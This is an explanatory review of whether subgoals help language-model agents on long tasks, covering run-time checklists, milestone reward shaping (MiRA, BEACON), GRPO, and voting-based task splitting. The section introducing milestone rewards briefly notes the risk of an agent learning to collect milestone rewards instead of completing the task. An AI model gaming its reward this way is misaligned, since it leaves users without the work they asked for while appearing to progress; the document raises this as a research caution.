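# Do Subgoals Help Language-Model Agents with Long Tasks?

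## Long tasks, sparse rewards and three uses of a subgoal

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website, a desktop or a text game, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. One proposed remedy is to set subgoals, which are intermediate conditions the agent should reach on the way to its final goal. Researchers use subgoals in quite different ways, and they disagree about whether the subgoals themselves produce the gains and whether rewarding an agent for reaching them changes what it learns to do.

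### How an agent works

At each step, a program around the language model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, sends the model the user's instruction, an observation of the current state and some record of earlier steps. The model responds with an action, such as a click or a line of typed text. The harness executes the action and sends back a new observation. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models for operating computers, in which desktop agents observe screenshots and web agents also receive the page's underlying structure. The loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches its step limit, and a final check then determines whether the attempt succeeded.

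A web page does not show what the agent searched for five steps ago or what is in the site's database, so researchers usually treat the past actions together with the current page as the agent's working state. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) report in *cotomi Act* that when a browser agent built at NEC kept full copies of past pages, the model's input grew to about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) by step 20. Replacing the old pages with short descriptions of what had changed cut the tokens used per step from 23,900 to 6,300 at about the same accuracy. NorthCUA's harness likewise drops old screenshots and can summarise earlier messages. An agent can therefore lose track of its progress because the record of it is no longer in the model's input.

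A task from WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks, illustrates the difficulty. The user wants to find a place in Pennsylvania where *The Chair* was filmed. An efficient agent finds the right Wikipedia article, reads the name of the college where it was filmed, and searches for that college on a map. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) traced one failed attempt to its third step, when the agent opened the article on a 2007 film called *The Chair* instead of looking for the television series, and the rest of the attempt followed from that mistake.

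The *horizon* of a task is the number of steps it takes. The reward in this task is *sparse*: the agent earns 1 if the outcome passes the final check and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit. An agent that opened the wrong article at step 3 earns 0, and so does one that identified the college but mistyped its name on the map. A single number at the end helps very little with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions caused the success or failure.

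Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 60% of the time and a thirty-step task 21% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this is only a rough guide.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues also sorted failed attempts on WebArena by type, using an automated analyser that agreed with human labels in 37 of 40 test cases. The most common type, at 42% to 49% of failures for the Gemini and Gemma models they examined, was getting stuck midway, which they defined as repeating the same actions or cycling through the same few states. They took this as a sign of poor planning and a reason to add subgoals. That is plausible, but agents may also get stuck for other reasons. A subgoal could well help an agent that has lost sight of the goal, but it is much less obvious what it would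 add for one that fails to notice that its last click did nothing.

### Learning from examples and from outcomes

The simplest way to train an agent is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example trajectories, the full sequences of observations and actions, from people or a stronger model, and adjust the agent's parameters to make the same actions more likely. SFT avoids credit assignment because it treats every demonstrated action as correct. But demonstrations of the filming task would rarely show an agent opening the wrong article and backing out, so a model trained only on them would learn little about how to recover from that mistake.

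Reinforcement learning lets the model, which this literature calls the policy, attempt the task itself, and makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The policy maximises its expected return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that training for language models commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1. With a sparse reward, every step of a successful attempt then has a return of 1 and every step of a failed attempt has a return of 0, so the sensible search at step 1 and the wrong click at step 3 get the same return.

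A *critic* is a model that can tell them apart, at least in principle. It predicts from a given state how well the episode will turn out, which for a 0-or-1 reward means the probability of success. Write $V(s)$ for the policy's average prospects in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for its prospects after it takes action $a$ there. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

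Suppose that, from the list of search results, the policy opens the television series half the time and the film half the time, and that it then succeeds in 60% of attempts with the series and 10% with the film. Its average probability of success is 0.35, so opening the series has an advantage of +0.25 and opening the film has an advantage of −0.25. Training on these advantages pushes the policy toward the series when it makes the choice, whatever happens later in a particular attempt. However, the critic has to learn these probabilities from the same sparse outcomes, and if it is badly calibrated, its errors carry over to the policy.

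Methods also differ in where their data come from. *On-policy* learning uses trajectories produced by the current policy. *Off-policy* learning can also use trajectories from other sources, such as older versions of the policy. *Offline* learning uses only stored trajectories, with no new interaction during the update. These categories can overlap in practice. NorthCUA's developers can update their model while long tasks are still running, so one attempt may span several versions of the policy. They describe the update as an off-policy approximation, although the underlying algorithm is normally on-policy.

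"Offline" covers two settings in work on agents. In the strict setting, the dataset is fixed and the agent does not act again until training has ended. In the other, offline training alternates with fresh interaction. MiRA, a method from Wang, Gooding and colleagues that learns milestone rewards from stored trajectories, uses the alternating setting. In each of six phases, the current policy makes new attempts, the offline update makes one pass over the collected data, and the updated policy collects more. The same researchers ran DigiRL, an earlier method for training agents to control devices, with six rounds of online interaction and a store of past experience.

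A strictly offline learner that overrates an action never gets to try it and discover the mistake, whereas an alternating learner does so in the next phase. Because MiRA gets plenty of interaction, a gain from it is not evidence that milestones can make up for a lack of interaction.

Most current on-policy training of language models uses no critic. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each task, the policy makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and a checker scores each one. Attempt $i$ receives the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \epsilon)$, where $R_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every action in the attempt gets that same advantage, and GRPO limits how far each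 update can move the policy. If two of eight attempts succeed, each action in the successes gets about +1.73 and each action in the failures gets about −0.58, even if it was a good early action. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 2%, this happens in 85% of groups. NorthCUA's developers deal with this by starting from tasks on which at least five trial attempts gave differing outcomes. GRPO is attractive because it needs less memory and compute. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* that dropping the critic saves roughly half of both. However, GRPO on its own does no credit assignment within an attempt.

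### Three places for a subgoal

Subgoals are much older than language models. In *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), Leslie Kaelbling made the goal an input to the learner, so that one system could learn to reach many goals, and any intermediate state could serve as one of them. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) formalised *options*, courses of action that last several steps. An option consists of a starting condition, a policy and a stopping condition, and reaching a subgoal is a natural stopping condition. Language models made subgoals much easier to write. A model can produce "the article on the television series is open" for a task that nobody prepared in advance, and a second model can judge whether the agent has reached it. A *milestone* is a subgoal whose completion a rule or a judging model can check.

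The most direct use of subgoals is as a checklist while the agent acts. The subgoals sit in the model's input, perhaps with completed ones marked, and the model's parameters don't change. This assumes that the agent can already do each part but fails because it loses track of the task. If so, the checklist should help without any training, and removing it should eliminate the gain. *cotomi Act* describes a variant in which, when the model's plan contains several independent subgoals, the harness starts a separate sub-agent for each, with its own short history. If that helps, it is probably by keeping each input small, which is a different mechanism from reminding the agent what comes next. Oyamada and colleagues measured this variant only in combination with picking the best of several proposed actions, and the pair added 3.9 percentage points on 179 tasks.

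Subgoals can instead supply reward or credit during training. In the filming task, an agent that found the right article but then made a mistake with the map would get credit for the first half of its work. Besides MiRA, the main example is BEACON, from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which adds milestones to GRPO-style on-policy training. The claim is that one pass-or-fail result per attempt gives an agent too little information to learn from, and milestones provide more. The finished agent need not see any subgoals, so the gain should remain when they are absent at test time. Unlike a checklist, milestone rewards carry the risk that the agent will learn to collect milestones instead of completing the task, because training optimises for reward.

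In the remaining use, a higher-level policy chooses each subgoal and another policy carries it out, so a thirty-step task might become five choices of subgoal and five stretches of six steps. The claim is that splitting the decision problem this way makes it easier to learn, because each policy has a shorter horizon. If that is right, a single policy that receives the same subgoals as text should do worse.

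Published systems do not always fit these divisions. For tasks that its agents keep failing, NorthCUA's harness saves the state of the software at each verified milestone and starts new attempts from there. Good successful attempts become demonstrations for fine-tuning. These milestones change which experience the model learns from, but not the reward or the agent's instructions. The overall success rate cannot separate the effect of the milestones from the effect of more and better demonstrations, so it does not show why such a system improved.

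### The test environments and their current scores

Most experiments on subgoals use a few environments. The step limits for the last three in the table are the ones Wang, Yan and colleagues set for BEACON.

| Environment | What the agent does | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Finds information and changes content on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map | 812 tasks | NorthCUA's tests allow 100 steps |
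| WebArena-Lite | The same, on a curated and verified subset | 165 tasks | As WebArena |
| ALFWorld | Does household errands in a text simulation, such as heating or cleaning an object | 3,321 training, 140 validation and 140 test tasks | Shortest solutions run from four steps or fewer to more than seven; limit of 30 |
| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that matches a description | 1.18 million products, 12,087 instructions, 500 of them for testing | Limit of 15 steps |
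| ScienceWorld | Runs virtual experiments in text, such as measuring a melting point | 30 task types in 10 domains | Often more than 30 steps; limit of 30 |

Wang, Yan and colleagues count an ALFWorld task as long when its shortest solution takes more than seven steps, a much lower threshold than the phrase "long-horizon agent" may suggest. For every method they list, the scores on long tasks are identical to those on one of ALFWorld's six task types, in which the agent must find and pick up two objects, so the two groups are almost certainly the same tasks. Comparing short and long tasks in ALFWorld therefore also means comparing different kinds of task, and length may not be the only reason for a difference in scores. In ScienceWorld, if tasks often need more than 30 steps, a limit of 30 makes some of them impossible for any policy.

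WebArena exists in several versions with different checkers. The original uses a mixture of programs and a language model, according to *WebChallenger* (2026). Oyamada and colleagues found enough false passes and false failures that they had three people check every verdict by hand. WebArena-Verified is a later release with audited tasks and reference answers, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Its checks are deterministic and, according to *Web$hell* (2026), compare the agent's final response and recorded interactions with criteria written for each task. Scores on the original and verified releases are closely related, but a gap of a few points between them means little.

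WebArena-Lite scores call for even more caution. The benchmark has 165 tasks, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points, and a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way if one treats the tasks as a random sample. The scores also do not carry over to the full WebArena set. Wang, Gooding and colleagues report that the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, after SFT, completed 30.9% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite and 18.8% in WebArena.

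The strongest systems now complete about three quarters of WebArena tasks. On the original benchmark, *cotomi Act* reached 75.7%, against 71.6% for the best earlier agent that Oyamada and colleagues list. On the 179 tasks that human volunteers had also attempted, it completed 80.4% and the volunteers 78.2%, a difference of four tasks. On WebArena-Verified, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* places NorthCUA-Pro, a model with 397 billion parameters, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, which each have more than two trillion. Scores are lower on *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and more varied benchmark, where the best agents finished 62.3% of tasks within 50 steps.

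Most subgoal experiments use far smaller models, which score far lower. *WebChallenger* lists 41.5% on WebArena for an agent built on a 9-billion-parameter model and 48.4% for one built on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the models that researchers train with milestones mostly have 12 billion parameters or fewer. A score of 43% from a model of that size is about thirty points below the best agents, but it can still be informative about the training method.

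BEACON's comparison on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld includes two large models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are several generations old and ran with a simple prompt and no training on the tasks. GPT-4o completed 48.0% of ALFWorld, 23.7% of WebShop and 45.4% of ScienceWorld, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 60.3%, 35.9% and 36.7%. Beating these figures with a small trained model shows how much specialised practice helps in a narrow environment, but not how that model would compare with a current frontier agent.

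## The case for subgoals while the agent is acting

A run-time checklist requires no training, so developers can use it even with models whose parameters they cannot change. If agents do fail because they lose track of where they are in a task, a checklist is an easy fix.

In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model breaks a problem into simpler sub-questions and answers them in order. In 2023, Archiki Prasad and colleagues extended the idea to interactive tasks. With their method, ADaPT, an agent first attempts the whole task and splits it up only if it fails. Both methods predate models that reason at length before answering, so their gains may not carry over to those models.

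More recently, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) tested a run-time checklist on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the March version of the paper that introduced MiRA. Their argument for the checklist starts from how agents fail.

### Agents that get stuck

The analyser that found so many agents stuck midway applies fixed rules in order. It first checks whether the agent ended the task with a wrong answer, and if so, it counts the attempt as a wrong termination. Otherwise, it looks for the repetition that marks an agent as stuck. An agent that repeats itself and then submits a wrong answer therefore does not count as stuck. The remaining categories cover agents that barely tried, agents that reached the right page but never finished, and everything else.

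The analyser disagreed with the human labels three times, always among the poor attempts and the others. It matched the labels on all ten stuck cases. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate of around 70%, but repetition is easy to recognise, so mislabelling is probably not a big problem.

Wang and colleagues describe the headline figure of 42% to 49% as a share of failures, but it is probably a share of all attempts. Their categories for Gemini 2.5 Pro (48.4% stuck, 9.5% wrong terminations, 6.4% poor attempts and 11.1% others) add up to 75.4%, which is close to the model's overall failure rate of 77%. If so, getting stuck accounts for nearly two thirds of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, and the case for addressing it is stronger than the headline figure suggests.

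The analyser also compares failed attempts with successful ones and marks the step where the agent first went wrong. For a loop, it marks the step where the loop began. A checklist has to help at that step, either by preventing the mistake or by making the agent notice that it has stopped making progress.

### How the checklist works

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the checklist before it starts. Its prompt contains the task, a view of the starting page and two worked examples for each type of website, and instructs it to produce exactly four milestones. The same model then does the task. At each step, it looks back through its screenshots and the log of its actions and answers three questions:

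- Which milestones has it achieved so far?
- Has it completed the current one?
- Which milestones should it achieve next?

The agent records which milestones it has completed as a row of ones and zeros, and uses this record when reasoning about its next action. If the current milestone is marked 0, the agent should plan actions to complete it. If it is marked 1, the agent can focus on the next one without working through the whole history again.

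Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a task on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent has to look through the user's to-do list and open the first item. Its milestones are to log in to the right account, go to the to-do page, review the list and open the first item. After the agent has opened the site and clicked the to-do icon, the record is [1, 1, 0, 0]. It then sees that the page lists the items and that it reviewed them in its previous round of reasoning, so it marks the third milestone as done. Finally, it clicks the link to the first item, a report about broken web addresses.

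The third milestone in this example is weak because reviewing a list doesn't change the page, so the agent marks it complete based only on its own reasoning. A simple program could, by contrast, verify that the to-do page is open. The same model does the task and judges whether each milestone is complete, so an agent that mistakes the 2007 film *The Chair* for the television series could easily mark "find the right article" complete too.

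It would be less likely to do so if the milestone named the series. One of the worked examples in the prompt is that same filming task, and its first milestone specifies the 2021 TV series. A subgoal can therefore give the agent information as well as structure. The plain Gemini agent in the comparison used WebArena's standard prompt, without the milestones or these examples, so the checklist was not the only difference between the two agents.

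Wang and colleagues later measured how closely milestones track success, using the same milestones and checker for different models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% of the attempts that completed every milestone succeeded, but only 76% of the successful attempts had completed every milestone. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 79% and 60%. An agent that follows its list too strictly could therefore waste steps on milestones it doesn't need, or abandon a route that would have worked.

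More milestones make this trade-off sharper. With Gemma, going from three to six raised the first figure from 73% to 85% and lowered the second from 61% to 56%.

### What the checklist gained

Without the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. With it, the model completed 32.1%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Site | Tasks | Without checklist | With checklist |
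|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 19 | 6 (31.6%) | 5 (26.3%) |
| GitLab | 30 | 9 (30.0%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| Shop administration | 35 | 12 (34.3%) | 13 (37.1%) |
| Map | 26 | 4 (15.4%) | 6 (23.1%) |
| Shopping | 45 | 6 (13.3%) | 13 (28.9%) |
| All, including ten not listed by site | 165 | 38 (23.0%) | 53 (32.1%) |

GitLab and shopping account for 13 of the 15 extra tasks. On Reddit the agent completed one fewer task, which is too small a change to show whether subgoals help or hurt there. A real fall would be plausible, because some Reddit tasks consist of repeating one action, such as upvoting every post by a certain user, and four milestones describe that badly.

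If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 9.1-point gain has a margin of error of about 9.6 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The types of failure changed as one would expect if checklists help agents out of loops. The share of attempts that got stuck fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, while wrong terminations rose from 9.5% to 12.0%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents that now get far enough to submit an answer. However, the percentages fit totals of 126 attempts without the checklist and 158 with it, not 165. The two sets of attempts apparently cover different tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

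Wang and colleagues dropped the run-time method and its 32.1% result from the November version of their paper, keeping only a remark that an agent could use its milestone record to re-plan while acting. They may have dropped the method only to narrow the paper, which now concentrates on training, but the March version is the only source for the run-time result.

### The arithmetic of checking and retrying

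A simple calculation shows why intermediate checks could matter so much. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a 20-step task with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Dividing the task into four segments of five steps does not help by itself, since the agent still has to get all 20 steps right. But now suppose that it checks its work after each segment and redoes a failed segment once. It gets through a segment at the first attempt with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$, and within two attempts with probability

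$$1 - (1 - 0.774)^2 \approx 0.949$$

The agent's chance of completing all four segments is $0.949^4 \approx 0.81$, and this adds at most about 4.5 steps on average. If the agent instead checked its work only at the end and redid the whole task after a failure, it would succeed 59% of the time and take about 33 steps on average. Checking early therefore helps when finding an error late would mean redoing much more work.

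The calculation assumes that the agent detects every failure, can undo it, and is no more likely to fail on the second attempt than on the first. Relaxing these assumptions takes away much of the gain:

| What happens to failed segments | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| No checks | 36% |
| The agent detects every failure and retries once | 81% |
| The agent misses half of the failures | 55% |
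| The agent cannot undo half of the failures | 55% |
| Half of the failures are mistakes that the agent always repeats | 58% |
| The agent misses half, and half of all failures are mistakes it always repeats | 46% |

Each assumption is doubtful for web agents. An agent that judges its own progress will miss some failures, as in the filming task. Some actions are also hard to undo. One milestone list in Wang and colleagues' paper ends with "Submit the post", and checking after that milestone is too late if the post is on the wrong forum. NorthCUA's harness can restore a saved copy of the software during training, but an agent on a live website cannot do this.

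The weakest assumption is probably that each retry has an independent chance of success. An agent counts as stuck because it keeps repeating the same actions, so stuck agents are the clearest example of retries failing in the same way. A checklist can help such an agent only if seeing that a milestone is still incomplete makes it try something different. The fall in stuck attempts suggests that this sometimes happens.

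### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for splitting up tasks avoids two of these problems because the agent checks its actions before carrying them out. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that attempt the puzzle in one go fail once there are more than a handful of disks.

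Meyerson and colleagues made a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting arrangement. For each move, their system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, solved the whole puzzle this way without error.

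Suppose each call is right with probability $p$, and the wrong calls all give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the chance of getting through $s$ steps is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With one error per 1,000 calls and a lead of three votes, the chance of completing the million moves is about 99.9%. For the 20-step task with 95% reliability, the chance is 99.7%, but the task takes about 67 calls instead of 20.

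The same analysis supports using very small pieces. Votes must match exactly, and two fully correct answers become rarer as each call covers more moves. The expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so they tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can make one. They also gave each call a complete description of the puzzle's state in a few tokens, which isn't possible for a website with a hidden database. A web agent already makes one call per action, so it has less to gain from shorter outputs. *cotomi Act* uses a related idea when it picks the best of several proposed actions.

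*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also split the puzzle into subproblems for Gemini 2.5 Pro, discusses the possibility that single-pass attempts fail because the model gives up when a full answer would not fit within its token limit. This benefit of splitting would matter for long written answers but hardly at all for an action as short as a click.

### When voting repeats the same mistake

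Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues state this condition, and their data mostly satisfied it. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers.

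*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle where the condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places on a line, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The models had the strategy and made one move per call, as in the Hanoi study. They made almost no errors on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. More votes could not help there, because the models kept choosing the same wrong move. OpenAI's o4-mini with voting solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at $n = 11$, 16% at $n = 12$ and none at $n = 13$. GPT-5.2 went from 100% at $n = 14$ to 0% at $n = 15$, then 96% at $n = 16$, so the length of the task did not cause its failure at $n = 15$.

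These results show that average reliability per step can be misleading. An agent that always gets nineteen steps right and always fails the twentieth also averages 95% per step, but it never completes the task, however often it retries.

Pushkin and Abbé made the pieces larger again at the hard steps. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, then took a vote on the move in question. This raised o4-mini's success rate at $n = 13$ from zero to 76%. Looking ahead apparently lets a model see that a wrong move leads nowhere, which it cannot see from a single move. Splitting did not always help GPT-5.2, which did better on the larger puzzles when it could make as many moves per call as it liked than when it made one.

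They also cite earlier work on such puzzles by Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who found that giving a model the full strategy hardly improved its results. If that carries over to web tasks, a list of milestones will do little as a plan, and any benefit will have to come from checking progress against it. Different models also struggled with different moves, which suggests that a second model might catch mistakes that the first would miss when voting or assessing its own checklist.

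### More thinking as an alternative

Wang and colleagues also report how Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate varies with its thinking budget, the number of tokens it may use for reasoning before each action. It completed about 24.3% of the tasks with 256 tokens per step, about 32.5% with 8,192, and about 26% with 16,384. The checklist agent, which let the model set its own thinking length, completed 32.1%. It was somewhat faster than the 8,192-token setting, taking 16.7 seconds per step compared with about 19.

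The paper is ambiguous about whether the fixed-budget agents had the checklist, which matters a great deal. The appendix with these results is about online reasoning via subgoals, which suggests they did. But the main text contrasts them with the checklist agent and calls the larger budgets a naive increase in computation, which suggests they did not.

If the runs with different thinking budgets did not use the checklist, a plain agent that thinks longer does as well as one with a checklist, and the checklist adds nothing beyond a reason to think. If they did use it, the agent with a checklist and 256 thinking tokens scored about the same as the plain agent's 23.0%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the additional thinking. Judging the checklist would then require the plain agent's score with 8,192 tokens, which the paper does not report. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method's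 success comes from more than additional computation, but their data do not establish that in either case.

The six-point drop at the largest budget also suggests that the results may be noisy. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary deliberation, which is possible, but swings of this size make it hard to conclude much from any single comparison.

### Comparisons with equal tokens

A fair test gives both agents the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran such a test on questions that require several linked facts. In one setup, a planner split the question into ordered steps, a separate call worked on each step with an equal share of the thinking budget, and a final call combined the results. In the other, the model answered in a single pass with the whole budget. These are the average accuracies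 over four models and two sets of questions:

| Thinking tokens | Single pass | Planner and steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results at the smallest budget, where neither setup produced useful reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the checklist experiment, scored almost the same with both setups on one set of questions at 10,000 tokens (69.2% and 69.1%), and higher with the single pass on the other (42.8% against 39.2%).

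Gemini models use their token budgets unevenly, which favoured the planner if anything. On one set of questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly twice as many thinking tokens with the planner as in a single pass, but scored lower (28.7% against 33.1%). The planner's steps covered about twice as many people, places and things, but tended to drift away from the question.

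Their theoretical argument is that a plan, or a summary that one call passes to the next, cannot contain more information about the answer than the original context, because it is computed from that context. Passing on only the summary can lose information. Splitting a task across calls therefore helps only if the model uses its full context poorly or if splitting leads it to use more tokens.

Splitting also uses up tokens itself. *PACE* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the reasoning tokens available to each call:

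$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B - \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k}{K \cdot T}$$

Here $B$ is the total budget, $K$ the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds, and $C_k$ the tokens that agent $k$ uses for prompts, role descriptions and copied messages. With a budget of 8,000 tokens and 500 tokens of overhead per agent, a single agent has 7,500 tokens for reasoning, while three agents exchanging messages over two rounds have about 1,080 per call. This reduction matters most for systems that hand subgoals to separate sub-agents. A single agent that keeps its own checklist loses only the tokens it uses for the three questions.

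Tran and Kiela tested models on written questions, where nothing changes while the model is thinking. A web agent receives a new page after every action, and a check can reveal that the last action failed. But a plain agent receives the same page, so the argument about information still applies unless the checklist leads the agent to look at something it would otherwise have ignored. Tran and Kiela also summarise a study of agentic tasks by Kim and colleagues (2025), who held computation equal. They found that using several agents helped mainly with weaker models and in harder settings, and that the benefits shrank or reversed as the underlying model improved.

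Tran and Kiela also looked for conditions where splitting works better. They corrupted the input to Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and kept the budget at 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single pass remained ahead. At 70%, the planner was clearly better, and the same happened when they masked tokens instead. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single pass stayed ahead throughout, though by a smaller margin. A web agent's history of old pages is long and cluttered but mostly accurate, so it is more like the text with irrelevant sentences than the text with random tokens.

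## Milestone rewards learned from stored trajectories

MiRA, a method from Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses milestones only during training. After each attempt, a separate model checks which ones the agent reached. The finished agent doesn't receive the milestones, so any improvement must come from changes to its parameters. A run-time checklist, by contrast, uses tokens at every step and requires the agent to judge its own progress.

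### The methods MiRA builds on

MiRA adds milestones to the method of *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trained small open models on web tasks with a reward for the final outcome only. Because there were too few training tasks, WebRL generated new ones from the tasks that the agent failed. It also trained an outcome reward model, a language model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. On WebArena-Lite, its Llama 3.1 8B agent completed 42.4% of the tasks, up from 4.8% before training, and its GLM-4 9B agent completed 43%, up from 6.1%. MiRA keeps WebRL's judge, its way of choosing tasks and its rule for updating the policy.

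The other baseline, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), trains agents to control phones and also learns from outcomes alone. It uses one value function to predict success from the instruction and another to score individual steps. It then trains the agent to imitate its own past actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

### Turning milestones into a progress score

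Gemini 2.5 Pro is the teacher and writes four milestones for each task, using the prompt described in the previous section. For a task that asks for the grand total of an invoice, the milestones are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice's details and find the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the checker. After the agent's attempt, it marks which milestones the agent had completed at each step.

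A reward at the moment of completing a milestone would leave all the steps in between without a signal. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the marks into a progress label that rises a little at every step. Suppose that the agent completes milestone $j$ at step $t_j$ and the next one at step $t_{j+1}$. The label for a step $t$ between them is

$$p_t = (1 - w_t)\,\frac{j}{K} + w_t\,\frac{j+1}{K}, \qquad w_t = \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}$$

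where $K$ is the number of milestones. Each milestone is worth $1/K$, and the label rises in a straight line from one to the next.

Wang and colleagues give an example of an attempt with three milestones and nine steps. The agent completes the first milestone at step 2 and the second at step 4. Step 3 is halfway between them, so its label is the average of one third and two thirds, or 0.5. The agent passes the check for the last milestone at step 6 but keeps scrolling and verifying until it ends the attempt at step 9. If the label reached 1 at step 6, these closing actions would get no reward. The last milestone therefore counts as complete only at step 9, and the label rises from 0.66 to 1 between steps 4 and 9. Step 7 is 60% of the way from step 4 to step 9, so its label is $0.4 \times 0.66 + 0.6 \times 1 \approx 0.86$.

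The straight line is a crude estimate of progress. In this example, each of the first four steps adds about 0.17 to the label and each of the last five adds about 0.07, only because the agent took longer to reach the last milestone. A pointless click also adds as much as a useful one on the way to the same milestone. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for each milestone's difficulty.

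A model called the potential critic then learns to predict these labels. It takes the goal, the actions so far and the current page as input and outputs a score $P(s)$ between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues built it from Gemma 3 12B and trained it to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the labels. The first training data came from attempts at 1,237 tasks by WebRL's Llama agent and a Gemma-based agent, both trained without milestones.

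The critic first trains only on successful attempts, since failed ones often contain detours that do not represent progress. This initial data also excludes attempts of 15 or more steps and those in which the agent repeated an action more than five times. The critic continues to train on successful attempts during reinforcement learning.

This makes the labels cleaner, but the critic is never trained on an attempt that goes wrong. In the filming task, no training example pairs the article on the 2007 film with a low score, so the critic might score that page as highly as the right one. The length limit is also awkward, because MiRA is supposed to help with long tasks. In tests, the trained agent took a median of 11 actions, and a quarter of its attempts took 17 or more. For those attempts, the critic has to extrapolate from shorter ones.

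### Combining progress with the final outcome

A second model, the value critic, estimates the probability $V(s)$ that the attempt will succeed. Every state is labelled 1 if its attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The critic learns to predict these labels by minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Because it also trains on failed attempts, it can learn that the article on the 2007 film is a bad sign. Wang and colleagues train the two critics separately, so milestone rewards do not affect the value critic's estimates.

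The agent's reward at each step combines the outcome reward $r_t$, which is 0 until the end, with the change in the progress score:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

Wang and colleagues set the shaping weight $\alpha$ to 0.3 after trying several values, so a step that raises the score by 0.25 adds 0.075 to the agent's reward. A step that lowers the score reduces the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that the added reward can change which policy the agent learns.

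The policy does not learn from $r'_t$ directly. It learns from a target that plays the role of an advantage:

$$A_t = \lambda\,[\,r'_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,] + (1-\lambda)\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

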